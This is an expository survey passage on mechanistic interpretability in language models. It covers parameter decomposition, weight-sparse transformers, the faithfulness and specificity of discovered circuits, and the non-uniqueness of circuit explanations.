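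Testing with an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each add a little noise to a logit, half raising it by 0.1 and half lowering it by 0.1. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps only the pieces that raise it shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want this to make all 100 pieces count as needed, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same r values for every text in a batch. This favours finding systematic flaws over exploiting noise in one text.

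The simplicity loss addresses a different problem, which is that one rank-one piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms. If g is always 0 or 1, a piece that is needed at eight positions contributes 8 log₂(1 + 8) = 25.4 to this loss, before averaging. Two pieces that are each needed at four positions contribute a total of 2 × 4 log₂(1 + 4) = 18.6. The loss on the number of needed pieces is 8 in both cases, so only the simplicity loss favours splitting the piece in two.

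### Rebuilding a language model from its pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Bushnaq and colleagues split its other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. An average token position needed 205 of these pieces.

To measure what the decomposition preserves, they compared its loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in training. The last column gives the share of the training computation after which the original model had the same loss:

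| Pieces kept (without the remainder) | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the needed pieces raises the perplexity from about 15 to 19, so these pieces leave out much of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore ruins the output, and the third aim is met only against a weak adversary.

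The researchers compared their pieces with transcoders, which are networks trained to approximate an MLP block's output from its input, using a long list of features that are mostly zero. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Transcoders replace the model's computation with a different one, which can seriously misrepresent how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model whose mechanism is known, cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour.

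When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks, their pieces increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. But they had trained the pieces to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When both were trained on the same kind of objective, the pieces were no longer better in every comparison, although they depended less on the exact training objective. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored g values below 0.1. They judged this by whether a language model could pick out the one text in a group that didn't activate a given piece.

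A clearer advantage is that the number of pieces in use seems to depend on the model rather than the user's settings. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a somewhat different count) remained in use each time. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, because the transcoders split broad features into narrower ones.

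### Attention spread across heads

The same method applies to attention, where it can find computations that several heads share. A head's attention score between two positions is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

score = Σ_c Σ_d (x · v_c) (u_c · R u_d) (v_d · y)

Here x and y are the inputs at the later and earlier positions, and c and d index the query and key pieces. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Each head's score uses only that head's part of each u vector, so one pair of pieces can act in several heads.

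In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a query piece and a key piece interact strongly at short distances in that head and in several others. Each piece is needed at more than 96% of positions. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. This is good evidence that the pair of pieces produces the behaviour, rather than one head.

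Another query piece is active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually needed only after "it", "there" or "here". This query piece interacts, mainly in two heads, with one key piece for "it" and another that is most active on "there". The resulting detector is crude, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Circuits for a pronoun and a bracket

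After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces behind this prediction, the researchers kept the decomposition fixed and searched for new g values, penalising every piece they kept. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once by simply keeping the selected pieces and removing the rest. The table shows the probability of "her" under three tests:

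| Search | Pieces kept | Selected pieces alone | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two paths. One carries information about "princess" to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other responds to the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun. Removing the last piece of the first path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

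For "The prince lost", the search without an adversary again found six pieces, which predict "his" even after "The princess lost". The pieces that carry the information are active in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model uses "his" by default unless something contradicts it.

The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they give it a higher probability than the full model does. They leave out whatever competes with "her", and the 150-piece circuit leaves out some of it too. The adversarial result shows that the output depends on the balance among many other pieces, but not that all 150 have anything to do with gender, since a piece can count as needed because it cancels another.

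The second case shows how a test without an adversary can mislead. After an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The search had kept five second-layer attention pieces, and removing them from the full model lowers this probability to 0.015. When the researchers removed them from the 158-piece circuit, with everything outside it ablated, the probability stayed near 1, as if the pieces didn't matter. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, much closer to the result in the full model.

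Removing one of two MLP pieces from the circuit lowers the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, depending on the piece, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other symbols, such as a closing round bracket, so it seems to detect that something is open but not what it is.

### Editing one piece by hand

Several pieces in the third layer are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced one piece's write vector u with a large multiple of the direction that raises the logit of "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, and its predictions after other uses of the colon are mostly unchanged.

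They compared this with LoRA, which they trained to make the same change without affecting the surrounding text. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers say they chose a task with unusually well-separated pieces. Because the edit discards the piece's original output, it confirms when the piece is active but not what that output did.

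### What the decomposition leaves open

The circuits describe how strongly one piece influences another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so a circuit alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also have no general measure of how simple a piece is. Some pieces still seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of their activation. The researchers don't know how robust a decomposition has to be to adversarial masks before explanations of single prompts can be combined into an explanation of the model.

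The compute required is another obstacle. Based on its stated dimensions, the importance function has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It is also a neural network that nobody has interpreted. It predicts which pieces the model needs on an input, but someone still has to work out why.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, raise the more basic concern that a learned decomposition may reflect its training objective rather than the model's computation. The stable number of pieces is some evidence against this. The concern doesn't apply if the original weights are already easy to interpret.

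### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes training transformers with few nonzero weights on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They raised the share of zeros gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

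The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15. The circuit's parts are neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single entries that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The nonzero weights between these parts are its connections. Each part has a trainable number. The part stays in the circuit when this number is positive and is mean-ablated when it is negative. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce both the task loss and the number of parts.

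At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. This comparison may exaggerate the difference because it counts connections to single entries of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found that in ordinary models these entries are a much worse unit than neurons. Removing the sparse model's circuit while keeping the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so by this test the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

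The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value to copy the type of mark to the final position, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

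The circuit for closing lists led to a stronger test. The model has to write "]" after a simple list and "]]" after a list inside another list. One attention head marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This average is an unreliable way to count brackets, because one bracket in 10 tokens and two brackets in 20 tokens both give 0.1.

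The researchers therefore predicted two mistakes. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model write "]]" after a simple list, and a very long nested list should dilute the average and make it write "]". The model made both mistakes, and the second test used the whole model, not just the circuit. These errors are better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the original task, because correct answers alone would have given no reason to expect them. The explanation is still simplified, since the researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

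### Size, capability and cost

With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed gives smaller circuits and a more capable model, since the nonzero weights can go in more places. The researchers tested models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion weights in total. They report that keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Longer training lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger, so it doesn't solve this problem.

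Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them writes that having to train new models is a downside, but they accept it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

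One possible way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations. The researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, whose probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. Editing a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the models share some structure, but the researchers describe them as preliminary.

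### Are the sparse circuits faithful?

The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". The adversarial experiments on pronouns and brackets give a separate reason for concern. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that searching for a mask without an adversary will generally produce misleadingly small circuits, and the OpenAI researchers search their sparse models this way. After finding a mask, they also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to improve its loss.

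They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which allows replacing any irrelevant part with any value it takes in training and swapping any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The successful predictions about lists are evidence for that circuit, but not for the circuits for the other 19 tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights rather than circuits, asking when each one matters across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, collected the positions where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing them. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight, 2.010 without it, 2.002 with the weight restored where the rule applies, and 2.009 with it restored everywhere else. Restoring the weight then recovers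 80% of the effect where the rule applies and 10% elsewhere. A rule passed if the first figure was at least 75%, the second was at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Passed on the original text (%) | Passed on new text (%) | Passed reliably on ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
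| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The figures cover only nonzero weights in MLP blocks. Sparse training clearly helps, although part of the gap between the sparse and ordinary models may come from measurement, because single weights in the ordinary models rarely have effects large enough to measure well. Even in OpenAI's sparse model, 85% of the sampled weights had no short rule that passed reliably. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

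## Testing whether the parts found explain the behaviour

A set of neurons may be both necessary and sufficient for a model to add two-digit numbers and still not explain how the model adds. The important neurons might differ from one sum to the next, leaving no common mechanism to describe. The model might also need the same neurons to answer science questions, in which case finding them reveals little about addition. Removing a random set of the same size might do as much damage. A different set might also pass the same tests but suggest a different explanation.

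### Whether the parts recur and are specific to the task

Li and Subramani examined the first three possibilities in five models with two to four billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and easy and hard science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge).

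For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the example's circuit is the 10% of the model's parts that score highest on it. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Circuits were built both from whole components and from MLP neurons, using two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG is the version of integrated gradients that moves the model's input from one prompt to the other, here in five steps.

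Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, c, g, h}, the task's circuit is {a, b, c}. The shares are 3/4, 2/4 and 2/4, so reuse is 58%.

The specificity gap for a task A is

gap = Δ_AA − average of Δ_AB over the other tasks B

where Δ_AB is the drop in accuracy on task A when the researchers zero the circuit for task B. If zeroing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and zeroing the other circuits lowers it by 35 on average, the gap is 25 points.

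The third measure is the necessity score from the section on ablation, which compares the circuit with random parts from outside it. These are the results across all models and tasks:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

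The same whole components tend to recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons recur less across examples, but removing a task's own neurons does more damage than removing another task's. Mean ablation gave similar gaps between own-task and other-task damage for EAP-IG, 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

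### What the component result depends on

The MLP blocks explain much of the result for components. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so an example's circuit can contain up to 24 components. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, every example's circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Circuits that contain nearly every MLP block are bound to resemble each other. Removing any of these circuits would probably ruin performance on most tasks, which would keep any specificity gap small.

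This also weakens the comparison with random parts. Li and Subramani say their random sets match the circuit in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. But the circuit sizes they publish imply that, for every model and task, the EAP-IG circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, so too few remain outside it to build a matching random set. Part of the necessity score of 0.56 may reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

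The attribution method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. For circuits of 50 parts, this means about 19 and 36 shared parts. Yao and colleagues found that RelP and integrated gradients agreed much more closely when they compared only the top 50 neurons for subject-verb agreement, so the methods may agree on the most important parts and differ on lower-ranked ones.

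Li and Subramani offer several explanations for the overlap between tasks. MLP blocks may perform general operations that every task needs, such as recalling knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form. Two tasks may also use different features that happen to lie in the same block, and a circuit made of whole blocks can't separate them. Or the reuse may be real and useful, because a model that applies the same operations to many tasks may generalise better. In that case the shared parts are worth studying for their own sake.

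A small case study supports the idea of general-purpose parts. The six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). One head is an attention sink. Another attends to whatever the task is about: the digits in addition, the "true" and "false" in logic problems, and the names in the indirect-object task. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks.

### What the neuron result depends on

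The neuron circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for CopyColors has about 6,900 neurons, while the one for ARC Challenge has only about 170. A task with a large circuit could therefore show a specificity gap just because removing more neurons does more damage.

But circuit size can't explain the gap for ARC Challenge. Removing the roughly 170 neurons in its circuit reduced the model's accuracy on that task by more than half. Removing the other tasks' circuits, which are about 15 times as large on average, reduced it by less than a third. This is good evidence that the neurons are specific to something in the ARC Challenge prompts. The random controls are less convincing, because Li and Subramani matched them for number of neurons but not for how active the neurons usually are.

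Low reuse has at least two possible causes, and measuring reuse alone doesn't distinguish them. The model may solve each example with different neurons, or it may use a common mechanism whose neurons are interchangeable or too weak to reach the top 10% every time.

The trade-off remained when Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and more than 90% for components. The specificity gap was about the same as for neurons, although the feature circuits were roughly a tenth of the size. They did not test models with more than four billion weights or tasks that need several steps.

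### Comparing circuits with random ones

A random control shows whether an effect is larger than one would expect from removing or keeping the same number of randomly chosen parts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits made of connections between components. Two were in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The other four, which researchers had discovered in trained models, continue repeated text, identify the indirect object, complete a year with a later one, and predict argument names in Python documentation.

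Shi and colleagues made random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each had enough connections. The discovered indirect-object and year circuits matched the full model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections did. The other two discovered circuits beat random ones with 30% of the connections. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model.

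Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

| Test | Requirement | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on 40–60% of prompts | None |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's | Repeated text |
| Minimality | No connection matters as little as ones added at random | Repeated text, Python |

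The two compiled circuits passed all three tests, but the indirect-object and year circuits failed all of them. Shi and colleagues could also remove unnecessary connections, about 20% of the indirect-object circuit and half of the year circuit, without making either less faithful.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but doesn't measure by how much. A circuit therefore fails if its logit difference is 0.001 too low on every prompt, but passes if it is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half, although the second circuit reproduces the model much less well. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a violation, and a violation is more likely to go undetected with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real violation.

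They also found that the damage from removing a circuit is an unreliable measure of its quality. With counterfactual replacement values, removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing only the indirect-object circuit or only the year circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### Several explanations for one network

Even if a circuit beats every random set, other circuits may work as well, since random sampling will rarely find them. In a very small network, one can check every possible circuit, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. This function can be computed in many ways, such as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), or (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x). Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas with at most three levels of logic gates.

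Their first search for explanations started from circuits. They tested every subset of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or some 45,500 explanations in total.

One neuron can have two labels. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we read any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5. Both labels fit the activations perfectly, and we may not be able to tell which is right from the labels of the other neurons.

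In their second search, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A group counted only if replacing its activations with those from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

These totals exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The first search also tests only sufficiency, so in the OR network it would accept A alone and B alone. The second search is more troubling because it uses interventions and still can't determine which of two algorithms the network follows. Preferring simpler, sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

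When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on up to four functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A language model does far more than four things, which gives some reason to hope that its explanations are less ambiguous than a toy network's. But it also has far more parts, and nobody can enumerate its circuits. Méloux and colleagues also examined a network larger than their toy ones, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers.

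### Scores that depend on the test

Faithfulness is an unreliable way to choose between rival circuits because their ranking can change with the replacement value, as it did for the four indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small. The score also depends on other details of the test. The hand-traced circuit originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement, ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and ablating every token position instead of respecting the positions named in the circuit lowered it. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections and specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. The order of the names in the prompt also affected the score.

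Miller and colleagues identified six choices that define such a test, including the size of the parts, the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They think the best combination depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

The MIB benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring so that methods can be compared. One track covers methods that find circuits, and the other covers methods that find where a model represents a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. In the first results, attribution methods and learned masks were best at finding circuits. For finding variables, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary entries of the model's vectors.

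The benchmark then became the basis of an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains in finding variables, from methods that project activations into a few dimensions or transform them nonlinearly. In the circuit track, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues tested combinations of several methods, for example by averaging the scores each gives a connection (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). The leaderboard stayed open to new entries after the competition.

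A method that ranks high in the circuit track finds faithful circuits under one fixed procedure. A circuit made mostly of MLP blocks that every task needs could still score well, because faithfulness doesn't measure whether a circuit's parts are specific to the task.

### Transistors that stop one video game

Specificity is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, so one can check whether the methods explain it correctly.

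Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors whose removal stopped only one game belong to simple circuits such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, and another game might well depend on them too. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

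The neurons that Li and Subramani found could be specific in the same misleading way. Each of their tasks has its own style of prompt, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =". Neurons that respond to "Compute" could have a large effect on addition and little effect on other tasks without doing any arithmetic.

The indirect-object task provides some evidence of this. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 autoencoder features shared across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the right name's log-probability by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. The second test removed at least four times as many features, which may explain some of the difference. A better test of specificity would reword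 the same sums and write other tasks in the style of the addition prompts.

Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study language models can come closer to this by comparing two prompts that differ in only one respect. But Jonas and Kording consider locating a function only a first step. One standard they discuss is describing a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them well enough to replace it with a synthetic part. The tests of recurrence, specificity and faithfulness don't require such a description.

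### Prediction and control without a full explanation

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique or complete to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the model does. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a well-known precedent, since they describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

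The comparison works only if rival explanations of a network also make the same predictions about new cases. Two circuits that reproduce the output on the original prompts may predict different outputs on unusual prompts, or different effects from editing a neuron. Researchers can use these differences to choose between the circuits. The explanation of how a sparse model closes nested lists passed such a test by correctly predicting two of the model's mistakes.

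Controlling a model's behaviour also doesn't require a full explanation of it. Someone who wants to stop a model from doing arithmetic doesn't need to know how it carries a digit, as long as removing certain neurons stops the arithmetic and leaves the model's other abilities intact. The neuron circuits only partly meet this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the addition neurons eliminated the model's accuracy on addition. But addition, CopyColors and the two sets of science questions each lost 26–31% of their accuracy, on average, when Li and Subramani removed the neurons for a different task.
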